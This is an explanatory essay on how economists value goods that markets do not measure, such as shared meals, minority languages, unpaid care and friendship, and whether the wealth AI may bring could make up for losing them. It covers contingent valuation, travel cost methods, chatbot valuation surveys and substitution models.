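# Preserving human values that markets do not measure through the AI transition

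## Which human values do markets fail to measure?

Non-market goods are things that people value but do not buy and sell, or whose price leaves out much of their value. Examples include friendship, a shared language, the care parents give their children and the satisfaction of doing a job well. The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over most of the work that people now do. Prices and wages guide much of what an economy produces and determine who earns a living from it, so goods that prices measure badly could shrink during the transition and its aftermath without anyone choosing to give them up.

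Take a weekly dinner for a family of four. USDA (2026), the US Department of Agriculture, put the cost of feeding a couple and two school-age children on its low-budget diet at $236.10 a week in June 2026, or about $11 a meal if the family eats three meals a day at home. Somebody also shops, cooks and washes up, and statisticians have a way of pricing that too. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's gross domestic product (GDP), keeps a separate account of unpaid work at home. For that account Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, treats the household as a firm that sells its services back to itself at market prices and makes no profit. The value of the dinner is then the sum of what went into it:

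$$P_G G = RK + WL + P_M M$$

Here $G$ is the amount of home cooking and $P_G$ is its price. $K$ is durable equipment such as the stove, $L$ is hours of work and $M$ is ingredients, and their prices are $R$, $W$ and $P_M$. BEA's *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts* (2019) set $W$ to the wage of general-purpose domestic workers for every task, so an hour of childcare counted the same as an hour of vacuuming.

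The Bureau of Economic Analysis's estimate of household production includes cooking a family dinner but not eating it together. The bureau counts an activity only if the family could delegate it to someone outside the household, which statisticians call the "third person" test. Cooking passes because a family could hire a cook, but parents can't delegate eating with their own children.

Yet eating together seems to matter a lot. In *Sharing meals with others*, De Neve, Dugan and colleagues (2025) used Gallup surveys from 142 countries and territories and found that shared meals predict wellbeing about as strongly as income or unemployment does. People who had eaten every lunch and dinner alone in the past week rated their lives at 4.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.2 for those who had shared one meal and 6.1 for those who had shared thirteen. In the United States in 2023, about one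 person in four had eaten every meal alone on the day before the survey, up 53% since 2003. De Neve and colleagues do not settle whether shared meals make people happier or happier people share more meals, and both may be true. Neither GDP nor the household account would change if the family bought the same food, cooked for the same hours and then ate in four separate rooms.

### What a price records

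A price is what a buyer pays for one unit of something, while willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get or keep it. The difference between the two is consumer surplus, and for some goods it is large. *How much is social media worth?* cites an estimate that eBay users gained a median surplus of $4 per transaction in 2003, or $7 billion in total. GDP counts final goods and services at their market value, so it excludes this surplus.

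A market can work well even when buyers pay less than they would be willing to pay. Most people who buy bread would pay more if they had to, and bakers still bake enough. Problems arise when a decision affects people whose gains and losses the decision-maker has no reason to consider, an effect economists call an externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) gives two standard examples: the owner of a polluting factory ignores the harm to a nearby homeowner and so produces too much, while a firm doing research ignores what others will learn from it and so does too little. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing the first kind of activity and subsidising the second. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the people involved might instead bargain with each other, provided that property rights are clear, bargaining takes little time or money, and everyone knows the relevant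 facts. That can work for pollution from one chimney, but it is hard to see how it would work for the friendliness of a street, which nobody owns and no one could write into a contract.

Public goods are an extreme case of positive externality. One person's enjoyment of a public good takes nothing from anyone else's (it is "non-rival"), and nobody can keep non-payers from enjoying it (it is "non-excludable"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives an example in which Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Sally pays for all of it, Bob listens for free and gains 100, while she loses 50. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money, and the same is true for her, so the station is never built even though together they value it at 200. A government could build it and tax them both,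 but it would first have to find out how much each of them values the station, and people who expect to be taxed in proportion to their answer have a reason to understate that value.

### Four ways a value escapes the market

Markets can fail to measure a value because no seller can charge for it, because people produce it outside paid work, because its price reflects only part of it, or because buying it destroys it.

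No seller can charge for a shared language. Patten (2018), in *Protecting Vulnerable Languages*, describes Montreal in the 1960s, where parents could choose between French and English public schools. French speakers made up more than 60% of the city, but around 90% of the children whose parents spoke neither language natively went to English schools. French-speaking parents also had reasons to consider English schools, since white-collar jobs increasingly required English. Patten supposes that these parents wanted both a flourishing French-speaking community and good prospects for their own children. They then face the same problem as Bob and Sally, but with many more people involved. One child's schooling makes no visible difference to the fate of French, so each family does best by choosing English, but if enough families do so, they lose a community they all wanted to keep.

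Only about 3% of French-speaking children in Montreal attended English schools at the time, so among French speakers the dilemma was more a fear about the future than something that had already happened. Patten also grants that a language is not open to everyone, since people have to learn it first and its books and films cost money. But once someone speaks French, no one can charge them for having other French speakers to talk to.

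Private decisions are also a poor guide to the value of a language. Wickström, Templin and Gazzola (2017) point out in *An Economics Approach to Language Policy and Linguistic Justice* that a person who learns a language benefits everyone who already speaks it, because they gain someone to talk to, and that the learner has no reason to count this benefit when deciding whether to learn it. Grin, an economist of language, uses the term "hyper-public good" for something that becomes more valuable as more people use it. Conversely, each speaker who stops using a language makes it a little less useful to the rest.

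Markets do not measure care at home because no money changes hands. By convention, GDP includes the vegetables that a farming family grows and eats, but not the cooking. Bridgman estimates that if US GDP and consumption included household production, it would have made up 16% of GDP and 30% of consumption in 2024. If a father takes a paid job and hires a nanny, GDP rises by his wage and hers, though the child may get the same hours of care as before. Unlike in the Montreal case, parents know what their care is worth to them and can weigh it against a salary, so a gap in the statistics does not by itself mean that families provide too little care. The harm comes when governments or firms base decisions on figures that leave the care out.

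Wages are a poor measure of pride in work. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists some of what a job gives people besides pay, including identity, status, social connection and a sense of contributing, and distinguishes the loss of paid tasks from the loss of roles that people value. A carpenter who loves her trade may accept lower pay than she could get elsewhere, in which case her pride shows up in the figures as cheaper labour. If a machine can do the same joinery for less, her employer compares its cost with her wage, and what the work means to her affects that comparison only as far as she can afford a pay cut.

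Friendship and honour are different again, because a paid companion or a purchased medal is not the thing the buyer wanted.

Markets miss many goods for more than one reason. A family dinner, for example, involves both unpaid work and company that nobody could buy. The four reasons are still worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Public money can support French-language schools, and better accounts can record unpaid care, but neither would provide friendship.

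### What "preserve" can mean

People who want to preserve a language may want different things. Some want to keep what its speakers have made, which an archive of recordings, grammars and novels can do even after the last speaker dies. Others want people to keep speaking the language and teaching it to their children, though it will then change, and their great-grandchildren may find today's novels hard to read. Still others want to protect people's power to choose, so that parents who want to raise a child in the language can do so in a place where the child will be able to use it. On this last view, nothing has gone wrong if everyone had a real chance to keep the language and they all gave it up.

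The reasons people give for preservation support different aims. Patten notes that some people regard a language as valuable in itself, much like a work of art, which is a reason to keep the language itself. Others care about it as part of who they are, or because a healthy culture gives its members an adequate range of ways to live. Wickström and colleagues similarly distinguish the claim that a person should be able to live a full life in their own culture from the claim that linguistic diversity has intrinsic value.

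These aims can conflict, as they did in Quebec. Bills 22 and 101, passed in the 1970s, required most children of immigrants who spoke neither French nor English to attend French public schools. The laws protected the use of French by taking a choice away from parents. Their defenders could reply that unrestricted school choice would eventually have removed a larger option, living and working in French in Montreal. Patten thinks the public-good argument can justify some special protection for a vulnerable language, within important limits where background conditions are just.

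The distinction matters for the AI transition because machines could serve one aim while doing nothing for another. An AI system might keep a dead language's literature readable, or write new poems in it. That could satisfy someone who cared about the texts, but it wouldn't help someone who cared about a community of speakers.

### Labour and the values that direct it

It is harder to tell how far the AI transition has gone for jobs than for the technology. In an August 2026 review of the economics of AI, Ruan found mixed evidence. One 2025 study recorded rapid adoption of chatbots with only small effects on earnings and hours worked, while another from the same year found that AI adoption reduced employment across US local labour markets. Both studies cover systems older than those of 2026, so they are weak evidence about what current ones will do. Ruan concludes that the evidence so far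 establishes neither that AI is harmless to workers nor that it will cause mass displacement.

In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that human labour would be "wildly uncompetitive" for almost every kind of job in the long run, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do. But he denied that human values must lose out along with human labour. He separated three things that usually go together: the labour, the values that direct it, and what is valued. When a parent hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep, the guard supplies the labour, the parent's care for the children directs it, and the children are what the parent values. In the present economy one person often fills all three roles, since most people work on behalf of their own values and largely for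 their own welfare. That need not continue, because AI systems could do the guarding and the earning while people still decided what the work was for.

Carlsmith calls this picture problematic in many ways, even "alien". It treats a person's values as something that can be extracted and given to a machine as instructions. It also requires that people still own or control enough for their instructions to have an effect, which they might not if their influence over the economy declined along with their wages.

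A further difficulty is that the separation works only for tasks where it does not matter who does them. The parents do not mind who the guard is so long as the children are safe, or who roasts the chicken. The third-person test, which BEA's statisticians use for another purpose, identifies these tasks. If a stranger could do the job and leave the family just as well off, then in principle a machine could too. Eating with the children, speaking French with one's neighbours and being somebody's friend all fail the test. The person's taking part is itself what the others value, so handing the activity to an AI system would end it.

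That gives such goods some protection, since no cheaper supplier can replace a father at the family table. But he may still lack the time or money to eat with his children, and they may prefer talking to a machine. This leaves open whether the AI transition puts shared meals, minority languages, care and satisfying work at risk, and what would keep them going if it does.

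## How do economists value goods that have no price?

Economists first took this problem seriously when they considered wilderness. In 1967 John Krutilla, of the research institute Resources for the Future, published "Conservation Reconsidered". Conservation economists had traditionally worried about running out of timber, ore and other raw materials. Krutilla thought technology might be making that worry out of date, but that it could not make a new canyon or bring back an untouched valley. According to the institute's *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017), most economists remember the article for its list of reasons for valuing the natural environment, which range from practical uses to the enjoyment of knowing that a unique landscape exists.

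Economists now call this existence value, meaning the value a person places on a thing's continued existence, apart from any use of it. A retired teacher in Ohio may want the Arctic's caribou herds to survive although she will never see one, and she might give up some money to ensure it. In Krutilla's view, her wish is as much an economic preference as a builder's wish for cheap timber. The same reasoning applies to someone who speaks no Welsh but wants others to keep speaking it. Carson (2012) notes in *Contingent Valuation* that market choices do not generally reveal such values, so economists have had to find them in other ways.

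### Inferring value from what people do

When people use a good, economists can often infer its value from what they spend to reach it. Suppose three towns of equal size are near a park that charges nothing to enter. A visit costs $10 in fuel and time from the nearest town, $20 from the middle one and $30 from the farthest. Residents of the three towns make 300, 200 and 100 visits a year, respectively. If the residents are otherwise alike, each extra $10 reduces a town's visits by 100, and nobody would come at $40.

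The farther towns thus show what people in the nearest town would do if the trip cost them more. One hundred of their 300 visits would still happen at $30 but not at $40, so those visits are worth about $35 each, or $25 more than the residents spend. Another hundred are worth about $15 more than they cost, and the remaining hundred about $5 more:

$$100 \times 25 + 100 \times 15 + 100 \times 5 = \$4{,}500$$

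The same calculation gives $2,000 for the middle town and $500 for the farthest. The park is therefore worth about $7,000 a year to its visitors beyond what they spend on getting there. Economists call this extra value consumer surplus, and this way of estimating it the travel cost method. The method is unreliable if keen walkers move to the nearest town to be close to the park, because visits from the other towns then no longer indicate how often the nearest town's residents would go if the trip cost more.

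House prices can serve the same purpose. Economists compare houses near the park with houses farther away, adjust statistically for differences such as the number of bedrooms, and treat the remaining price gap as the amount buyers pay to be near the park.

Both methods depend on people spending money. The teacher in Ohio doesn't drive to the Arctic or buy a house there, so either method would put the value of her concern for the caribou at zero.

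### Asking people instead

In the 1940s a few economists suggested that a survey of a representative sample could stand in for a vote on a public good. The modern version is the contingent valuation survey. An interviewer describes a problem and a government plan to deal with it, and explains that if the plan goes ahead the household will have to pay through a tax or a utility bill. The interviewer then names one amount and asks whether the respondent would support the plan at that cost. Researchers vary the amount at random across respondents. If 70% say yes at $10, 40% at $50 and 10% at $120, those shares trace out a demand curve. Researchers can use it to estimate the average amount a household would pay, then multiply by the number of households to estimate the plan's total value.

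The compulsory payment and the yes-or-no question are meant to keep answers honest. People who expect to be taxed according to their answer may understate how much they value the good, and people who expect never to pay can say whatever they like. Carson and Theodore Groves showed that a take-it-or-leave-it offer with unavoidable payment gives respondents the same incentives as a binding ballot, but only if they believe the government might act on the results.

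The method became a legal matter after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. The state of Alaska funded a survey by Carson and five colleagues, who put the American public's willingness to pay to avoid another such spill at about $3 billion. Other economists estimated the loss from cancelled recreation in Prince William Sound at $4 million. Almost all of the larger figure therefore came from people who had no plans to go there. Exxon also settled for about $3 billion, but about $2 billion of that was the company's own spending on response and restoration.

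After the settlement, Exxon held a conference to present research it had sponsored for the case, which concluded overall that contingent valuation was unreliable. The US Department of Commerce responded by convening a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In 1993 the panel cautiously supported the method, concluding that well-conducted studies were reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point when assessing damages, including the losses of people who never used the place. It also said that surveys meant for litigation should use experienced interviewers, question people face to face, follow a rigorous sampling plan and pass a "scope test". In this test, researchers describe a smaller version of the good to one group and a larger version to another, then check that the second group offers to pay more.

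The panel wanted this test because critics suspected that people have a set amount in mind for the environment in general and offer it no matter what the researcher describes. William Desvousges and colleagues had found an apparent example when they asked three groups of people in a shopping mall what they would pay to prevent oil from killing 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The three groups offered about the same amount.

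Carson answers that the questionnaire also told people that "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the bird population was at stake. An ecologist who read those descriptions might have seen little difference either. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study in the same setting with 1% and 10% of the population, respondents offered significantly more for the 10%. Carson's reply is a good one if respondents cared about the population. But elsewhere in the same article, Carson argues that people can lose something from knowing that animals suffered, even if their numbers recover. People who feel that way should be willing to pay more to spare 200,000 birds than 2,000.

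### Hausman, Carson and the state of the dispute

Carson and Jerry Hausman restated the two sides' cases in the same journal issue in 2012. Carson had been principal investigator for the economic part of the government's damage assessment, and Hausman had edited the volume of papers from Exxon's conference. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, called the method "hopeless". He argued that people overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands, that what they would pay for a good differs too much from what they would accept to lose it, and that their answers do not vary properly with the size of the good. He thought this was because respondents often have no stable preference to report and are "inventing their answers on the fly".

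On overstatement, Carson cites a review of experiments in which one group had to pay and another knew that its answers would have no effect. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35. He doubts that this gap matters much for surveys whose respondents think they may influence policy. He and his colleagues had also compared 616 pairs of estimates for goods that economists can value both by survey and by behaviour, such as fishing trips. The survey estimates were on average 0.89 times the behavioural ones. On scope, he counts 30 studies in which people offered more money for a larger good. In two large studies, on chemical deposits off Los Angeles and a conservation zone in Australia, they offered almost twice as much.

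Carson makes a strong case that surveys can work for things people use. Comparing survey answers with behaviour gives much weaker support for surveys of existence value, because people can value a good without visiting it, which leaves no travel costs to check against. The best check on these surveys comes from ballots. In the few US cases where a survey used nearly the same wording as a ballot measure, its results came close to the vote. But those measures usually mixed goods that voters would use with goods they would not.

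Economists also disagree about what to do when the evidence is poor. Carson thinks the alternative to a survey figure is to count the good as zero, which he says is never likely to be right. Hausman would give such studies "zero weight in public decision-making" until their problems are resolved, but he does not conclude that the goods are worthless. He would leave the decision to Congress, or to appointed trustees who work out what it would cost to repair the damage. Carson objects that restoration can end up providing something different from what the public lost, and gives the extreme case of compensating for the loss of all the wetlands of San Francisco Bay with prairie in Nebraska. Similarly, a museum of equal cost would not make up for the loss of a community of people who speak the same language.

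Governments use contingent valuation despite the criticism. By 2012 researchers had run thousands of studies with it in more than 130 countries, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had relied on it to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) answered Hausman's criticisms in *From Hopeless to Curious?* but did not claim to have settled the debate. The OECD, which advises governments on appraisal, describes the method as still controversial despite its wide use in policy.

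### Paying to keep a good and being paid to lose it

Hausman's second complaint bears directly on goods that AI might displace. Willingness to accept is the least money a person would take to give something up. For ordinary goods, it should be close to willingness to pay. Someone who would pay at most $3 for a loaf of bread will not usually demand $30 to give it up.

For public goods, the amount people would pay to get something can be far below the amount they would accept to give it up. There are at least two explanations. Hanemann showed in 1991 that standard theory predicts a large gap when a good has no close substitute, which also determines whether greater wealth can make up for losing it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. According to Carson, a review of many studies found that the gap was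 about as large when real goods and money changed hands as it was in surveys.

Suppose a town council could replace its librarians with an AI system and save $100 a month for each resident. A pensioner with $50 a month to spare can't offer more than that to keep the librarians, but she may well want $300 a month to make up for losing them. If all residents feel as she does, the council should replace the librarians if it goes by what residents would pay, since $50 is less than the saving, and keep them if it goes by what residents would accept, since $300 is more. The right measure depends on whether the council regards the librarians as something the residents already have and may keep, or as something they must buy back from the taxpayer.

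The theoretically correct measure depends on who starts out with the right to the good, which economic theory does not settle. For harm from an oil spill, the correct measure is willingness to accept, since the public already had a clean coast. The Alaska survey measured willingness to pay, so on this reasoning its $3 billion estimate was too low. The choice of measure could matter more each year during the AI transition. If wages fell, people would be willing to pay less for human librarians, even if they cared about the librarians as much as ever.

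### Care, culture and free software

Statisticians have mostly avoided these questions when valuing care at home. The US household account values each hour at a domestic worker's wage. Another approach uses what the parent could have earned in paid work, so an hour of a surgeon's childcare is valued at several times an hour of a cleaner's. Researchers in the Netherlands have instead used contingent valuation to estimate the value of an hour of informal care.

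The American approach would give odd results in an economy with capable household robots. If robots halved the wage of domestic workers, the labour part of household production would also halve in the accounts, though parents might spend as many hours with their children and the children might benefit just as much. The lower figure would be a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to replace the parents' chores, but it would be a serious mistake to read the fall as a decline in the value of parental care.

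Economists have also used surveys to value museums, historic buildings and the performing arts. Many people would pay something to keep open a theatre they never attend. The cultural economist David Throsby separates the economic value of a work or building from its cultural value, which includes its beauty, its spiritual meaning and its place in a community's history. He doubts that willingness to pay can fully measure cultural value. A parishioner and a tourist might each offer $30 towards the roof of a medieval church. But if the parish dissolved and the building became a well-kept concert hall, the parishioner would lose nearly everything they valued in it, while the tourist would lose little.

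Free software is a simpler case, since people use it every day and mostly pay nothing. Researchers led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson have proposed GDP-B (the B stands for "benefits"), a measure that adds the consumer surplus from new and free goods to the usual accounts. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) estimated in *GDP-B* that counting Facebook would add between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and that counting improvements in smartphones would add about 0.63 points.

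The team has since applied the method to AI chatbots. For Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, about 1,900 American users answered a survey in March 2026. Each saw one amount between $1 and $500 and said whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

$$\Pr(\text{accept } p) = \Lambda(\alpha + \beta \ln p)$$

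Here $p$ is the amount offered, $\Lambda$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and the data determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The curve crosses one half at about $11, so half of all users would give up chatbots for a month for that much. To get the mean, the researchers added up the share of users who would refuse at each price from zero to $500, which came to $124.50. Multiplying by users and months gives the national figure:

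$$\$124.50 \times 115.33 \text{ million} \times 12 \approx \$172.3 \text{ billion a year}$$

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raises this figure to $183 billion for July 2026. More people were using the tools than in March, but the average user valued them slightly less.

The mean is about eleven times the median, so a minority of respondents with high valuations accounts for most of the total. About 12% of respondents turned down even $500, and counting each of them at $500 contributes roughly $60 of the $124.50 mean. Their true valuations may be higher, in which case the total is too low. But nobody had to go through with the trade, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer differently when the money is real.

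Economists have valued chatbots by willingness to accept, the usual measure for goods people already have. But people also already have human librarians, colleagues and teachers. If an analyst measured chatbots by what users would accept to lose them, and librarians by what residents would pay to keep them, the choice of measures alone would bias the comparison towards AI.

### When everyone would rather leave together

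The chatbot survey also has each person imagine giving up the tools alone. For products that people use partly because others do, this can give an answer with the wrong sign. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students that varied who else would leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students knew that the experimenters would later draw an amount of real money at random and offer it only to those whose earlier answers implied they would accept, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

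| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Users want $55 | Users want $47 |
| The student, while others on campus also get an offer to leave | Users want $39 | Users want $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus | Users would pay $24 | Users would pay $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and non-users | They would pay $43 | They would pay $9 |

The average TikTok user, then, would have to be paid $55 to quit alone but would pay $24 to have everyone quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. Among users who wanted a platform gone, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users. As a check, the researchers also asked about a maps app, which has no social side,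 and only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without it.

The result for Instagram is less secure than the one for TikTok. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having it on campus, and the average value is only -$6. The survey answers also do not fully match the payments. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app in the experiment, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Users may find a month's break together more attractive than abolition. College students are also unusually heavy users, so other groups may feel differently.

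Even with those doubts, the experiment shows that the usual measures of benefit leave something out. The published article, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), points out that standard measures of consumer surplus take everyone else's consumption as given. By those measures, TikTok made these students better off, but it made them worse off once the researchers counted the effect on people outside the platform. A study of school choices in Montreal that looked at one family at a time could likewise have missed a shared wish to keep French alive.

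The same could be true of some uses of AI. A student may value a chatbot mainly because her classmates have one, or a worker because his colleagues' output has raised his manager's expectations. Others may value it regardless of who else uses it, as people value maps. The $172.3 billion figure does not separate these cases, because the survey had no question about everyone giving up AI together, though adding one would cost little.

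### A separate account for human benefit

In a 2026 preprint that sets out a new theory of value for economies after AGI, Ruan makes the more radical proposal that firms and governments record human outcomes separately from revenue. Ruan argues that as the cost of copying a diagnosis or a lesson falls towards zero, its price will become a worse measure of how much good it does. An AI system may also shape the preferences that surveys and purchases are supposed to reveal, in which case people's willingness to pay for the system is poor evidence that it benefits them.

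A firm that adopted the proposal would publish its ordinary accounts alongside a record of who gained and who lost from an AI deployment, covering areas such as health, relationships and meaning. It would compare these outcomes with what would have happened without the deployment. National statisticians would keep GDP for what it measures well and add similar accounts. Nobody would have to put a dollar value on friendship. A firm also could not offset a severe harm with a large gain elsewhere, because the proposal sets minimum levels for things like health and personal agency, and these must be met however large the total gain is.

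Ruan illustrates this with two firms that use the same AI system to halve the human hours needed per unit of output. One dismisses staff quickly and passes the gains to shareholders. The other shares the profits, shortens the working week and moves people into mentoring and care. The two firms score about equally on conventional measures, but would differ greatly in the separate account.

The proposal would help by making visible the losses that a company can now overlook, but it is much less clear that it would change decisions. Ruan concedes that the second firm may need to invest more initially. If the two firms compete, a better entry in a second account does not pay for that investment unless customers, investors or the government reward it. The framework is also entirely conceptual so far, with no formal model or worked accounts from a real business.

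Ruan's approach still requires trade-offs. Carson observes that governments implicitly value a good even when they leave it unquantified. They value it without limit if they forbid any harm to it, and at zero if they leave it out of the analysis. Ruan deliberately places unlimited value on minimum levels of certain goods, which seems right for goods so basic. Above those levels, someone still has to decide how much companionship to give up for a given improvement in medicine. Ruan leaves the weights to public deliberation and accepts that some options will have no clear ranking. This is more candid than using a single index, but it gives a town council with one library budget less help than even a rough figure would.

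### Which goods these methods can reach

Surveys are best suited to goods for which no seller can charge, such as a shared language. A city could ask all its residents what tax they would pay to keep French-language schools open, and a well-run survey would capture the concern of parents and of people who only want the language to survive. But Carson claims reliability only for "well-defined public goods", and a programme of schools is much better defined than a gradual weakening of common culture over thirty years. He also reports that respondents often misunderstand small risks. Surveys are therefore likely to work better for particular remedies than for the threat from AI as a whole.

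A government can use time-use records and replacement wages to estimate how much unpaid care work families do. These measure the labour well, but they are a poor guide to what a child gains from having a parent do it.

Economists can estimate part of the value of satisfying work by comparing wages, as they already do to estimate how much extra pay people want for dangerous jobs. If carpenters earn $5 an hour less than they could in a duller trade, the difference is a rough minimum for how much those who stay value the work. But if employers stopped hiring carpenters, economists would have no wages to compare, even though the carpenters would still love their trade.

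Friendship is the hardest case. Many people would refuse to name a price for a friend, and some philosophers think they are right to reject any common scale. Still, a woman who spends $600 to attend an old friend's wedding values the visit at $600 or more, and an economist could add up such trips like visits to a park. The total might justify cheaper trains or longer holidays, though these would not help anyone who has no friend to visit.

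## Can greater wealth make up for losing them?

AI could make food, housing, medicine and most manufactured goods much cheaper. Even if people also ended up with worse relationships or a weaker shared culture, they might be better off overall if the extra wealth can make up for those losses. Economists have argued for decades about a similar trade, in which a society uses up its oil and forests and leaves later generations factories and knowledge instead.

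Solow (1992), in *An almost practical step toward sustainability*, argued that each generation owes the next "a generalized capacity to produce economic well-being" and not, as a rule, any particular thing. A country may burn its oil if it builds up enough machinery, skill and scientific knowledge to leave its descendants at least as well off. Economists call this view weak sustainability, because it requires only that total wealth, counted broadly, does not fall. Advocates of strong sustainability hold that some goods have no adequate substitute, so a society has to keep them.

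Solow assumed that producers can always replace a scarce resource with more labour and equipment on reasonable terms, but he made an exception for unique assets such as Yosemite and the Lincoln Memorial, which he thought nearly everyone would want to preserve for their own sake. The two views therefore differ mainly over how many goods are like Yosemite. Copper is not, because another conductive metal can usually replace it. A language is harder to classify, because another language would work just as well for buying bread but not for reading one's grandmother's letters.

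### A model with two goods

Economists study such trades with a model in which a person's wellbeing $U$ depends on material consumption $C$ and a non-market good $E$. In Hoel and Sterner (2006), in *Discounting and Relative Prices*, $E$ is environmental quality, but it could also stand for time with friends or the health of a local culture. A common version of the model is:

$$U = \left[(1-\gamma)\,C^{\frac{s-1}{s}} + \gamma\, E^{\frac{s-1}{s}}\right]^{\frac{s}{s-1}}$$

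Here $\gamma$ is the weight on the non-market good, and $s$ is the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one good makes up for less of the other. If $s$ is below 1, it does so only poorly. (At exactly 1 the formula takes a different form, in which the two goods are multiplied together.)

The shadow price of $E$ is the price it would have if its full value to people were counted. In this model it is the amount of extra $C$ that would just make up for losing one small unit of $E$:

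$$P = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{C}{E}\right)^{1/s}$$

When $s$ is constant, the shadow price therefore grows at about this rate, where $g_C$ and $g_E$ are the growth rates of the two goods:

$$g_P \approx \frac{g_C - g_E}{s}$$

Suppose AI makes material consumption grow by 10% a year for ten years while $E$ stays the same. Consumption ends up 2.59 times as high. If $s$ is 0.5, the shadow price is multiplied by the square of 2.59, or about 6.7. If $s$ is 2, it is multiplied by the square root of 2.59, or about 1.6.

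People are better off in both cases despite the higher shadow price, because they have more material goods and as much of the non-market good as before. But they would now need much more in return for giving up a little of $E$. If $s$ were 0.5, a council that relied on a ten-year-old estimate of a youth club's value when deciding whether to close it would be using about one-seventh of the right figure.

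The effect can be strong enough to cancel discounting, which gives future costs less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts for less than $1 today. Hoel and Sterner describe a case in which consumption grows by 2.5% a year, environmental quality is constant and $s$ is 0.5, so the shadow price also rises by 5% a year. The two rates cancel, so losing a unit of $E$ in a hundred years matters about as much as losing it now.

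Hoel and Sterner ran a simulation with the same growth rate and $s$, in which the environment initially made up 10% of the value of everything people enjoy. Its share reached 50% after 90 years and 90% after 180, although the environment itself had not changed. If consumption grew by 10% a year, the share would reach 50% in about 23 years.

### When no amount of wealth is enough

So far $E$ has stayed constant. To see what happens when it falls, take the version of the model in which $s$ is 0.5 and the two goods have equal weight:

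$$U = \frac{2CE}{C+E}$$

If $C$ and $E$ both start at 1, then $U$ is also 1. Setting $U$ equal to 1 and solving for $C$ gives the consumption that would leave people as well off as they were at the start:

$$C = \frac{E}{2E-1}$$

If $E$ falls to 0.6, consumption must triple. If $E$ falls to 0.5, the denominator is zero and no finite amount of consumption is enough. However rich people become, $U$ always stays below $2E$. The same calculation for other values of $s$, again with equal weights, gives very different answers:

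| What is left of $E$ | $C$ needed if $s$ = 0.5 | $C$ needed if $s$ = 1 | $C$ needed if $s$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | 2 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | No amount is enough | 10 | 2.84 |
| 0 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | 4 |

Which column is right matters little for small losses, but for large ones it matters more than anything else in the model. Hoel and Sterner also prove that if consumption grows forever while $E$ shrinks at a steady rate, wellbeing eventually rises if $s$ is above 1 and declines if $s$ is below 1. Faster growth in consumption, which AI might bring, doesn't prevent that decline.

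The threshold of 0.5 depends heavily on the equal weights. If the non-market good has a weight of only one-tenth, a 12.5% increase in consumption makes up for losing half of it, and compensation becomes impossible only when nine-tenths of it is gone. The threshold is also meaningful only if the good can be measured. Forest can be measured in hectares, but it is much less clear what having half as much friendship would mean.

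The model also has just one person, who both bears the loss and receives the gain. In practice, one person may bear the loss while another receives the gain. A rise in average consumption does nothing for a lonely pensioner if the whole increase goes to the owners of AI companies.

### What the estimates cover

Much depends on the value of $s$, but Sterner and Persson (2008) simply assumed it was 0.5 in *An Even Sterner Review*. The title refers to the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report that called for rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Critics said its conclusions depended on an unusually low discount rate. Sterner and Persson took a well-known climate model, kept the higher discount rate that one of those critics preferred, and added an environmental good that initially provided 10% of people's wellbeing. The best policy then held carbon dioxide to about 450 parts per million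 in 2100, compared with more than 600 without the added good. When they raised $s$ to 1, the effect almost disappeared.

They admitted that a good estimate of $s$ was hard to find, particularly for a single good representing all of nature, and explained why an average would mislead. Farming produces about a quarter of the world's output by value, so losing 1% of it might cost about a quarter of 1% of output. Losing half would cost far more than an eighth of output, because people would pay almost anything for the remaining food. When some goods are harder to replace than others, the least replaceable ones dominate the total as they grow scarce. Sterner and Persson suggest that freedom from war and social upheaval is one of these. If friendship is another, a finding that people can easily do without most non-market goods would be weak evidence that they can do without friends.

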